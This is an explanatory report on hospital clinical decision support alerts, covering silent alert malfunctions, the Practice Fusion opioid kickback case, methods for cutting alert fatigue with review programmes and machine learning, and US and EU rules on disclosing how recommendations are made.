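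Nobody ignored a warning in this case. GPs who followed the score carefully were the most likely to be misled by it.

### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

In February 2013, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston was demonstrating the hospital's alerts, including one for amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid gland. The alert was supposed to remind doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. He opened the records of several test patients who met these conditions, and no alert appeared.

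Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the failure to November 2009, when amiodarone's internal code changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the rule, which still checked for code 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts still worked. Patients who started it later had the new code, but they would not have triggered the alert in their first year anyway. The number of alerts therefore held steady for a year and then slowly declined. Over the whole period the alert appeared 23,519 times, about 9,800 fewer than the team's model predicted.

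The discovery prompted the team to plot the daily count of all 201 active alerts. The count for one of them, a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, dropped to zero in 2009 and recovered in 2011. Massachusetts law requires this test. Someone had added conditions for the child's sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by mistake, and both were left blank. The software treated a blank condition as false, so the rule could never trigger an alert.

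The fault lasted 850 days, and the team estimates that 176,708 alerts failed to appear. The number of children affected is much smaller, because the same alert can appear several times in one visit. Someone eventually removed the two conditions without recording the change. The change log was incomplete, so the team had to restore backup tapes to find out what had happened.

Users notice much sooner when a fault produces too many alerts. After a software upgrade at the same hospital, the EHR recommended a mammogram, a cervical smear and a cholesterol test for a healthy two-month-old boy. The system produced about 1.24 million alerts during the fault instead of the expected 381,000, and users complained at once. In another case, a drug classification service failed after a restart and reported that no drug belonged to the group that includes aspirin. The EHR then recommended these drugs for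 heart patients who were already taking them. Users reported the problem almost immediately, but the hospital took weeks to find the cause.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 physicians in charge of hospital information systems. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users' reports. Only six had found any by reviewing reports on how their alerts were performing. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't give a national rate. But Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found patterns similar to the hospital's across organisations and EHR systems, including changed codes and faulty upgrades.

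Small errors in a list of codes can also cause false and missing alerts. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases involving the way a patient takes a drug. A common mistake was to include routes by which little of the drug reaches the bloodstream, so that a rule might warn about an eye drop as if it were a tablet.

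None of this shows that a patient was injured. Doctors could have ordered the thyroid and lead tests without a reminder, and many probably did. The danger grows if they rely on the reminder, because they may take its absence to mean that the test isn't due.

Missing warnings can matter more in emergencies, and one may have contributed to the infant's death during the AI Consult study in Nairobi.

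### An opioid alert paid for by a drug company

Practice Fusion, an EHR company in San Francisco, gave doctors its software for free and earned money partly by charging drug companies to create alerts. From 2013 it discussed an alert about pain with a maker of extended-release opioids, which are strong, addictive painkillers released slowly over many hours. Court papers call the drug company "Pharma Co. X", later identified as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin.

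The Department of Justice's criminal charge, *United States of America v. Practice Fusion, Inc* (2020), quotes emails that document the plan. The companies at first considered a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but dropped it in favour of one that would increase sales. In a 2015 presentation, Practice Fusion listed patients who had never taken opioids as a target. An employee calculated that the alert would bring the drug company 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue. He told colleagues to keep the calculation out of the written proposal: "We'll walk the client through the ROI [return on investment]".

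The companies signed the contract in March 2016 for about $1 million, and the alert went live that July. Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, describe how it worked. The alert first prompted the doctor to record a pain score. If the patient reported a score of four or more out of ten twice within four months, or had chronic pain, the software offered a menu of treatments that included opioids, whatever the patient's condition. Extended-release opioids are meant only for severe, lasting pain that other treatments can't control, but the menu also appeared for patients with milder pain.

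The alert ran until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times, according to Fierce Healthcare. In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes the case as the first criminal action against an EHR company. Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks for the opioid alert, and more than $26 million of the total was for criminal fines and forfeiture. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims, including some about 13 other sponsored alerts. The company did not admit those claims, and no court ruled on them.

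To find out whether the alert changed prescribing, Li and Zhou compared 5,401 doctors who adopted Practice Fusion's software before 2016 with about 52,000 similar doctors in the same areas who used other systems. The table shows the average number of long-acting opioid prescriptions per doctor per year under Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for older people.

| | 2013–2015 | 2016–2018 | 2019–2021 |
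|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion doctors | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Other doctors | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Prescribing fell in both groups as the dangers of opioids became better known, but it fell more slowly among Practice Fusion's users. After adjustment, they wrote 5.9 percent more of these prescriptions than expected while the alert was running, or about 0.8 more per doctor per year. From 2019 to 2021, mostly after the company had removed the alert, the gap was 11.6 percent.

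The alert is a more likely cause of the gap than slow adoption of the new opioid guidance that the federal government published in 2016, the year the alert began. Practice Fusion's free software may have attracted small practices that were slower to follow the guidance. But slow adoption should have affected short-acting opioids too, and Li and Zhou found no increase in those.

The injuries are harder to measure. A 1 percent increase in an area's Practice Fusion users was associated with a later 0.48 percent increase in Medicare patients needing treatment for opioid abuse. Because this comparison is between areas, it doesn't show that the patients who needed treatment had doctors who saw the alert.

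Li and Zhou attribute the lasting effect to habit. The gap persisted among doctors who had moved to a new area or employer and so had new patients, so existing patients' addiction is unlikely to explain it. The gap was smaller in states where the settlement had attracted more public attention. If Li and Zhou are right, switching off a bad alert does not undo its effects, and hospitals should also tell doctors that the advice was wrong.

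Good advice may create a different kind of dependence. Li and Zhou cite a six-month study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) in which 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the gut with a camera, became worse at detecting disease once an AI assistant was no longer available. If a hospital's AI system fails for a day, its doctors may therefore perform worse than they did before it was installed.

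### Which of these failures were alert fatigue?

Alert fatigue explains a case only if a correct warning appeared, a clinician failed to respond properly, and the number or irrelevance of other alerts was the reason. The antibiotic and phenytoin overdoses meet the first two conditions. The third is plausible in both, but the evidence for it is other people's interpretation after the event. In both cases, a badly chosen default also created the error that the alert was supposed to catch.

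*Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a law review article, distinguishes mistakes that a system's screen design encourages from errors in the system itself. The remedy depends on which kind occurred. Removing irrelevant alerts might have helped the prescriber at UCSF, but it would not have helped the patients with wrong QRISK2 scores or the children whose lead reminders never appeared. In Practice Fusion's case, patients were safer if their doctor dismissed the alert by reflex than if the doctor read it and followed its advice.

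### Why harm is undercounted

The best-known cases, such as the 38-fold overdose followed by a seizure, were dramatic, and someone chose to make them public. Most harm from alerts would look like ordinary illness. The extra deaths in the kidney trial, if the alert caused them, were spread over two hospitals and many months among patients who were already seriously ill. Their doctors had no reason to suspect the alert, and only the randomized comparison revealed the difference.

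Hospitals also depend on users to report faults, and users can't easily report an alert that fails to appear. Their reports may also not reach the right people. At Brigham and Women's, clinicians often knew about malfunctions that surprised the hospital's safety leaders and software developers. Wright's team could investigate because the hospital had written its own EHR and had the source code. Most hospitals buy their EHRs, so they would need the vendor's help to investigate.

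Few studies of interaction alerts follow what happens to patients. The Pennsylvania hard stop would have counted as a success if judged only by how clinicians responded to it, and the kidney alert as a modest success, since it led to more tests and better documentation.

Other counts overstate the harm. The 176,708 missing lead alerts and 270,000 doubtful heart scores far exceed any plausible number of injuries, and Wong's figures include events that were only possible. There is no reliable total of patients harmed by alerts or by the lack of them.

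Hospitals rarely look for such harm because they assume an alert can do little damage. Wilson and colleagues were allowed to run their trial without patients' consent because of the same assumption. After seeing the deaths in the non-teaching hospitals, they wrote that "the assumption of minimal risk proved incorrect".

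## How can hospitals cut alerts without losing the ones that matter?

An alert is worth showing when its expected benefit is greater than the cost of the interruption:

p × c × h > t + s

Here p is the chance that the alert is right about the patient, c is the chance that a correct alert changes what the clinician does, and h is the harm that this change avoids. The alert's downsides are t, the clinician's time, and s, the harm from weaker responses to other alerts.

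Interruptive alerts take little time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took about 71 hours, or just under five seconds each.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a hospital compares two alerts. One warns that a doctor has ordered methotrexate every day for a patient with arthritis. Such patients should take it once a week, and daily doses can kill. The other warns that a new drug is related to one on the patient's allergy list. To measure harm and time in the same unit, the hospital decides how many minutes of clinicians' time it would spend to prevent each kind of harm.

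| | Methotrexate alert | Related-allergy alert |
|---|---|---|
| Appearances per month | 50 | 10,000 |
| Chance that it is right (p) | 40% | 1% |
| Chance that a correct alert changes the order (c) | 50% | 5% |
| Harm avoided (h) | 6,000 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Benefit per appearance (p × c × h) | 1,200 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| Time per appearance (t) | 0.08 minutes | 0.08 minutes |

If the time they take were the alerts' only drawback, the hospital should keep both. But suppose the allergy alerts make clinicians less attentive, so that they correct 40 percent of the wrong methotrexate orders instead of 50 percent. Of 20 wrong orders a month, they now correct eight instead of ten. The harm from the two extra overdoses equals 12,000 minutes, or 1.2 minutes for each allergy alert. That is four times the allergy alert's benefit, so the hospital should remove it or turn it into a passive display.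 Even a drop of two percentage points in the correction rate would cancel the benefit.

Hospitals can estimate p by reviewing charts and c by comparing later orders with and without the alert. They rarely know s, since even the New York study could not prove that extra reminders caused weaker responses. The formula also omits the harm done when a clinician follows a wrong alert, which hospitals should subtract from the benefit.

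### Clinician-led review at Vanderbilt

A hospital needs a list of its alerts before it can decide which to cut. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville had 419 in early 2020, not counting those its technical staff were already changing. These alerts appeared 488,425 times a week, and clinicians accepted them 1.5 percent of the time. The hospital recruited volunteers to review them in a programme called Clickbusters, which McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022) describe in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*.

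The organisers sorted the alerts into 141 groups and recorded who had built each one, which clinical expert had advised on it and who received it most. They then ranked the groups by a burden score:

burden = total appearances + 10 × overrides of interruptive alerts

The flu vaccination alerts appeared 39,740 times, and clinicians overrode 6,681 interruptive ones, for a score of 106,550. An alert about bronchiolitis, a lung infection in small children, scored 4,398. The score is useful for deciding which alerts to review first, but it includes neither p nor h, so a vital alert and a useless one can score the same.

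Each volunteer chose an alert and followed ten steps, which come down to this:

1. Study the rule, how often the alert appears, how often clinicians accept it, and why colleagues changed it in the past.
2. Read a sample of cases in which clinicians dismissed it, along with their comments, and write to the people who receive it most.
3. Check the current medical evidence and decide whether the alert should exist at all.
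4. Discuss any change with the departments it affects, then build and test it outside the live system.
5. Release the change, confirm the same day that it has taken effect, and keep watching the alert and related measures of care.

The organisers awarded points for each step, as well as gift cards and a "golden mouse" trophy. In two rounds of about three months, 24 people reviewed 84 alerts. The hospital switched off 10, changed 42 and left 32 unchanged. One volunteer changed an alert about high blood pressure in children from a pop-up to a mark beside the reading.

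Alerts fell by 71,227 a week, after the team adjusted for the pandemic by subtracting the decline in alerts that nobody had changed. This is 14.6 percent of the starting total; McCoy and colleagues report 15.43 percent because they added together the percentages for the two rounds. VUMC (2022) wrongly described all of the removed alerts as interruptive; the hospital had only 42,982 interruptive alerts a week to begin with.

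More than half of the reduction came from switching off one unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness, which had appeared about 40,800 times a week. A primary care doctor with no certificate in building alerts reviewed it. The other 83 reviews together cut the total by about 6 percent. A hospital that can't run a full programme could therefore start with the few alerts that appear most often.

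The programme took fairly little time to run. Its leaders spent about 120 hours preparing it, and volunteers spent from two hours to more than 20. McCoy and colleagues did not measure whether patients did better or worse.

### Finding malfunctions at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic had about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, too many to review one by one. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) looked for those that most needed attention. They used the EHR's own reporting tool to examine overrides in Mayo's hospitals from January to June 2023, excluding drug interaction and drug allergy alerts.

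The team first ranked the alerts by number of overrides and looked for any whose daily count had at least doubled or halved. It then broke the overrides down by hospital, profession and department to find alerts that caused trouble in one place.

Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides; eight had been stable, and three had risen sharply. A panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff reviewed the stable ones and explained why people dismissed them. The most overridden alert, a reminder to check which drugs a patient took at home, appeared 303,166 times, and clinicians overrode it 99 percent of the time. Pharmacists and doctors share this task, and the reminder appeared whenever a doctor began before the pharmacist had finished.

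About half of the interruptions concerned regulations or other compliance rules. A hospital can't simply delete these, but it can check whether each rule requires a pop-up or only the task the pop-up prompts.

The panel did not recognise one of the three rising alerts, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the recorded infection. It had surged in April 2023 and soon made up almost 10 percent of overridden alerts. Technical staff found no fault in the rule. Interviews showed that Mayo had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and that the alert served two groups. Infection control staff wanted a list of patients to check, while bedside nurses got a pop-up about a job they did not consider theirs. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert silently to infection control staff only. They report no results from after the change.

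The case shows why each alert needs a named owner, even years after its launch. Mayo asked for a report on each new alert within three months of launch, but after that it was unclear which clinician was responsible for the alert. An owner in infection control would probably have foreseen the effect of the new mask policy.

The method is much better at finding alerts that appear too often than ones that have stopped. The Boston lead-test reminder that did not fire for 850 days would never have appeared on a list of the most overridden alerts. Hospitals also need an automatic check that notifies an alert's owner when its daily count rises above or falls below its usual range.

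A silent run before launch can catch some faults earlier if reviewers check a random sample of the stored alerts against patients' charts to estimate p, the share of alerts that are right. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If five of those alerts are right, the true share could be from about 2 to 11 percent. That estimate is still precise enough to reject an alert that needs to be right a third of the time to be worth showing.

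### Filtering by the patient's history

The same alert can be useful for one patient and pointless for another. In Birmingham, 52 percent of drug allergy alerts concerned a drug that the patient had received since the allergy was recorded, and in 56 percent the patient received the drug again under a new order after 2023. Masud and colleagues propose converting such records into explicit statements that the patient tolerates the drug, which an alert rule can check.

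Based on their proposals, a filter could work like this:

1. A doctor orders codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy.
2. The software finds that the patient has taken codeine since the allergy was recorded.
3. It searches for signs of a reaction to those doses, such as an order for an antihistamine or a description in the notes.
4. It checks a list of drugs for which earlier tolerance is a poor guide. The antibiotic vancomycin, for example, can cause a reaction in someone who has tolerated it before.
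5. If it finds no problem, it replaces the pop-up with a line of text giving the date of the last dose.

Applying the filter to that 52 percent would have removed up to 52,776 pop-ups in a year and cut the average from 11 per patient to about five. But nobody has tested it on live orders. Masud and colleagues note that commercial EHRs mostly let hospitals filter allergy alerts only by the type and severity of the reaction, so a hospital would need its vendor's help. Filtering dose alerts this way is riskier, because a patient who tolerated a dose last year may have kidney failure now.

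Software could go further and correct the allergy list itself. The review *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) treats this as a question of governance as much as technology. A correction would prevent false alerts wherever the list is used, but a mistaken one would remove the warning for every later prescriber.

The best-studied allergy filter is much simpler. Many EHRs warn doctors not to give cephalosporins, a large group of antibiotics, to patients with a penicillin allergy, although the risk of a reaction is low. Obeying this warning can do harm. Russell, Krekel and colleagues (2023) note in *Suppressing the Penicillin-Cephalosporin Allergy Cross-Reactivity Alert* that patients with a penicillin allergy often get alternative antibiotics, which can lead to more deaths, more resistant bacteria and longer hospital stays.

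Macy, McCormick and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Removal of a Warning Against Cephalosporin Use*, compared a Kaiser Permanente region that removed the warning for patients with a penicillin allergy with one that kept it. Doctors in the first region prescribed more cephalosporins to these patients, and the researchers found no significant increase in anaphylaxis, the most dangerous kind of allergic reaction. BJC HealthCare in St. Louis made a similar change in 2021, when it stopped showing the alert for non-serious reactions. Montefiore in New York removed the alert in 2024, according to Miller, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Penicillin Allergy Cross-Reactivity Alert Removal on Antibiotic Prescribing*.

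### Predicting which alerts clinicians will dismiss

Machine learning can filter alerts without anyone writing a rule for each. Developers label past alerts by whether the prescriber acted on them, then train a model to predict that response from details such as the drug, dose, patient and prescriber. The software hides a new alert if the model predicts that the prescriber is very unlikely to act on it.

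*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies of machine learning for drug alerts. Liu and colleagues used the largest log, 3.5 million alerts from the University of Utah in 2019. They set their filter to keep at least 99 percent of the alerts that prescribers had acted on. The best model could still hide 54 percent of all alerts, and prescribers had acted on 19 percent of those that remained.

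By these figures, the filter would hide 541 of every 1,000 alerts, including one of the roughly 89 that prescribers had acted on. That seems a very good trade, although over a year the filter would hide about 3,100 alerts that prescribers would have acted on.

The other 540 hidden alerts are a more serious problem. The calculation treats each of them as safe to remove because a prescriber dismissed it, but prescribers also dismiss correct warnings. Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 alerts about kidney function, of which 200 are correct. Its tired doctors act on 50 of the correct ones and dismiss the other 950 alerts. A model that predicted their behaviour perfectly would hide all 950, including 150 correct ones, and still score 100 percent on the developers' test. Later logs would not show the mistake, because nobody can respond to a hidden alert.

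Clinicians' responses to alerts are often poor labels for training a model. Doctors in the Korean emergency department described earlier responded wrongly to about 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, judging from the figures in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*. The experts in the Nairobi trial considered most responses to red warnings unjustified. In Birmingham, a model that predicted "override" for every allergy alert would be right 98.9 percent of the time, but using it to filter alerts would hide them all.

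Developers can avoid this by training on experts' judgements instead. In a French study that Graafsma and colleagues describe, a system called Lumio Medication looked for orders that needed a pharmacist's intervention. Its PPV was 74 percent, compared with 54 percent for the existing software. It caught 74 percent of the orders that needed intervention, compared with 69 percent, and none of the errors it missed was life-threatening. The test covered only 412 patients, however, and expert labels cost much more than a log of clicks.

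A hospital that trains a model on overrides can limit the danger by always showing the most severe alerts. It can also keep showing a small random share of the alerts the model would hide, and have pharmacists review them.

Vanderbilt uses a model that predicts which alerts clinicians will dismiss and explains the prediction, so that people can decide whether to revise the rule, according to VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024). Some dismissals turned out to have causes beyond the alert itself, such as workflow or staffing problems. This approach is safer than an automatic filter, which would have hidden those alerts and left the problems in place.

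### Flagging unusual prescriptions

Outlier detection replaces written rules with a model of normal prescribing. The software learns from many past records which drugs and doses are likely for which patients, then flags orders that are very improbable for the patient. For example, if almost everyone who takes a certain drug has diabetes, it can flag an order for a patient with no sign of diabetes, even if no expert wrote a rule about that mistake. *Better medicine through machine learning* gives MedAware, a commercial Israeli system, as an example of this approach.

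Doctors at Sheba Medical Center in Israel used MedAware on an internal medicine ward after it had run silently for several months. The table compares MedAware with the hospital's existing rules, using figures from Graafsma and colleagues. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | Existing rules | MedAware |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 1,000 orders | 371 | 4 |
| Share of alerts that were clinically relevant | 16% | 85% |
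| Share of alerts that changed practice | 5.3% | 43% |
| Relevant alerts per 1,000 orders | 59 | 3.4 |
| Changes per 1,000 orders | 20 | 1.7 |

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that MedAware caused over eight times as many prescribing changes as the old system. This is true per alert, but the old system caused about 12 times as many changes in total. A hospital that replaced its rules with MedAware would get 99 percent fewer alerts but would also lose most of the prescribing changes, some of which may have been unnecessary.

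MedAware is therefore better suited to running alongside the rules. About 60 percent of its alerts at Sheba came after the prescription, when something in the patient's record changed, and the old system made no such checks. *Partnerships* also cites a study at two Boston hospitals, where MedAware produced 10,668 alerts. The existing software would not have generated 68 percent of them, and reviewers judged about 80 percent of a sample clinically valid. The study used past records, so it can't show whether doctors would have acted on the alerts. TechTarget quotes the research team as saying the value of such alerts depends on how clinicians respond and how much harm the alerts prevent.

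An unusual prescription can also be correct. A patient with a rare disease may need a drug that few similar patients take, and a specialist may have a good reason for a high dose. A bigger weakness is that the model misses common mistakes. If doctors at most of the hospitals in the pooled data prescribe an antibiotic for too long, the model treats this as normal and never flags it. Written rules can catch such a mistake because they are based on medical evidence rather than usual practice.

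A Korean hospital combined the two approaches for children's outpatient prescriptions, and alerts fell from 1,613 to 158 a month. Of the system's alerts, 73 percent identified actual prescription errors (the positive predictive value). The system missed about one error in five (its sensitivity was 81 percent).

A newer system, MedGuard, checks whether a patient's drugs fit the recorded diagnoses. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) describes a test on 438,596 prescriptions. The system sent alerts for 2.28 percent of them, or about 10,000, and doctors accepted 57 percent of the alerts. But doctors could accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record as well as by changing a drug. Adding a diagnosis makes the record more accurate but doesn't necessarily make the patient safer. The test also had no comparison group.

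### Language models as reviewers

Language models can help people revise alert rules. In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023), a Vanderbilt team asked ChatGPT to improve seven alerts that people had already reviewed for Clickbusters. Five clinicians rated 36 suggestions from ChatGPT and 29 from people, and were not very willing to adopt ChatGPT's unchanged. The 20 best-rated suggestions included nine from ChatGPT (25 percent of its suggestions) and 11 from people (38 percent of theirs). Today's models are far stronger and would probably do at least this well.

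A language model can also check prescriptions directly. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025) tested this on 91 invented prescribing errors in 16 specialties. Pharmacists working with the model were 61 percent accurate, better than pharmacists or the model alone. For errors that could cause serious harm, they were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists alone. Overall, they still missed about four in ten errors, and 43 percent of what they flagged was wrong.

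Using a model to revise an alert rule is safer than having it judge each order, because a person can read and test the new rule before it affects anyone. A model that judges each order separately can make a different mistake each time, so reviewers would have to keep sampling its decisions.

### Did patients come to harm?

Most studies of alert reduction measure the number of alerts. The Vanderbilt, Mayo, Birmingham and Utah teams did not measure whether patients were worse off with fewer alerts, and the Sheba comparison measured changes to orders. Of the ten machine-learning studies that Graafsma and colleagues reviewed, only two put their system into practice, and none tested it at an outside hospital. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes machine-learning suppression as feasible only at single sites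 so far.

The Kaiser study and the Dutch intensive care trial of alerts limited to high-risk drug combinations are exceptions. Patients in the Dutch trial received fewer of those combinations and spent less time in intensive care, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024). This is the strongest evidence that a hospital can show fewer alerts and make care safer. However, four of the nine units had not used interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the benefit may have come from introducing good alerts rather than from showing fewer.

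When a harm is rare, seeing none after removing an alert is only weak evidence that the removal was safe. If none of n patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. So a hospital that sees no reactions in 3,000 patients can rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, but not a rate of 1 in 5,000. Only a very large health system, or several hospitals together, could collect enough cases to study severe allergic reactions. Clickbusters has since grown into an international project. Its website, *Building the movement*, lists funding for multi-site studies of patient outcomes among its aims.

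A hospital can also use its EHR to turn off an alert for randomly chosen patients, much as Yale randomized which patients' clinicians saw its new kidney injury alert. If more patients come to harm without the alert, the hospital can restore it. Random removal makes sense only for alerts of doubtful value, so hospitals should not test the methotrexate warning this way.

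## What must clinicians legally be told about a recommendation?

American law does not require a standard explanation with every recommendation. A company can often keep its software outside the rules for medical devices by letting clinicians check the basis of the advice. Otherwise, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence that the software is safe and effective before the company sells it.

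The choice comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Under the Act, decision support is not a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from the body or laboratory equipment, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as published studies and guidelines.
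3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition has the most influence on what clinicians can find out. FDA recommends that the software or its documentation give them, in plain language:

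- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the data it needs about the patient, and how good those data must be
- how the developers built and tested it, including whose records they used and any groups of patients for whom it is untested or unreliable
- the facts about this patient that led to the advice, including any missing or unexpected values

A company may meet the condition in another way. But FDA doesn't accept that software for urgent decisions can meet it, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review anything and is more prone to automation bias.

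### Three tools under the four conditions

The table applies the conditions to three tools described earlier.

| Condition | Drug-interaction warning | Sepsis alert | Similar-patient comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met | Met with single test results, but not with hourly readings | Met with diagnoses and single readings |
| 2. Medical information | Met if it rests on drug labelling or peer-reviewed sources | Met with ordinary chart data | Unclear for unpublished pooled records |
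| 3. Recommendation to a professional | Met | Not met: it gives a specific diagnosis | Met if it lists options |
| 4. Independent review | Met if clinicians can see the source | Not met: the decision is urgent | Met only with full disclosure |
| Likely result | Not a device | Device | Depends on what it discloses |

The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings among its examples of exempt software and advises developers to link each one to a trusted, current source. The warning about warfarin and naproxen would be exempt. The suggested order for acetaminophen is less clearly exempt, because a single named substitute could count as a specific treatment instruction. A company can avoid this problem by listing two or more suitable painkillers. In the experiment by Altinger and colleagues, doctors were also more likely to switch when they saw such a list.

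FDA lists an alert that detects sepsis as an example of a device. Showing the sepsis score in a column of the ward list instead of a pop-up would probably not change that, since FDA also intends to regulate software that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours. However, the guidance names no commercial products and does not bind companies or courts.

Two of FDA's examples come close to a treatment comparison built from ordinary hospital records, though none is exactly that. In one, software ranks chemotherapy drugs by their results in a database of clinical studies. It does not count as a device because the doctor can read the full study reports and see which studies best match the patient. In the other, software ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but it is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or show which studies best match the patient.

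A large dataset can't replace this information. FDA also describes software for planning follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It is a device because doctors can't see which data it considers, how the cases were distributed across the sites, or which variables influenced its advice.

By the same reasoning, the blood pressure diagram by Ng and colleagues would have to show how the software chose the similar patients and state that the software had no data on doses. Full disclosure might secure the exemption, but the comparison could still be confounded.

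### What changed between 2022 and 2026

FDA's previous guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), was stricter about single recommendations and risk scores. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chair of a Senate committee, argued that some of the 2022 guidance's limits had no basis in the statute. FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction to the new version on 29 January.

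| Output | 2022 guidance | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Device | Still fails condition 3, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Risk score | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for some longer-term scores, but still regulates short-term ones |
| Time-critical alert | Device | Device |
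| Explanation of the method | Summary of the logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, in as much detail as the user needs |

FDA calls its new policy on single recommendations "enforcement discretion". The software still fails the third condition, but FDA chooses not to act. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that this lets FDA change its mind later. FDA also does not define "clinically appropriate", so each company must judge whether its software qualifies.

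Whether FDA would regulate a risk score depends largely on how far ahead the score predicts. FDA would not regulate a score that predicts future heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts, so it probably would not regulate the ten-year equations described earlier. It also would not regulate an estimate of death within 90 days of a lung transplant. Its examples don't show where the limit falls between one day and 90 days, so it is unclear whether FDA would regulate a 30-day readmission score.

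The change in how urgent alerts are treated has little practical effect. In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that urgency no longer counts under the third condition but still counts under the fourth. Software must meet all four conditions to avoid being classified as a device, so an urgent alert is still a device.

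FDA still listed the January guidance as final in September 2026. The agency's plans for the following year include final guidance on AI-enabled devices and a draft on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Tools like AI Consult, which write new advice for each patient, may therefore face more specific rules.

### The "source attributes" rule

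A separate federal rule required EHR companies to describe their predictive models, whether or not FDA treated those models as devices. The rule is part of a certification programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to let users see 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining it. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the duty applies to any predictive tool that a company supplies as part of its certified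 product, even if another company developed it.

Clinicians did not necessarily see this information beside a score. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a company could show the plain-language description directly, place it behind a further click or link to it. A nurse answering an alert at night would rarely look it up. The description was more useful to the committee that decides whether to switch a model on. For example, if a committee had learned that the first Epic sepsis model was built on data from three health care organisations and used billing codes, it would have had good reason to test the model locally. An honest funding entry would also have shown that a drug company paid for Practice Fusion's opioid alert.

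The requirement is about to end. On 26 October 2026, ONC finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes the 31 attributes and the related duty to manage the tools' risks. The rule was published on 28 October and takes effect 60 days later, on about 27 December, except for a few parts that take effect on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). The requirement was therefore still in the regulations in early December.

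According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC argued for the change on the grounds that nobody had shown the descriptions to be clinically useful, and it also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first argument is somewhat persuasive, since other kinds of explanation have done little to help clinicians spot wrong predictions. But a description can be useful to a hospital choosing software even if it never changes a clinician's decision.

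Companies will still face some pressure to disclose. Those that want FDA's exemption, or its enforcement discretion for single recommendations, must still let clinicians review the basis of the advice. Hospitals can also demand the same facts in their contracts, though small hospitals have less bargaining power than large ones.

### Europe: device law now, AI duties later

The European Union regulates more decision support as medical devices than the United States does. In *Snitem* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications or excessive doses. The warfarin warning is therefore a medical device in the EU, although it is exempt in the United States.

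The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers of software that informs diagnosis or treatment to supply instructions covering the software's purpose, performance, limits and remaining risks. Such software generally belongs to class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

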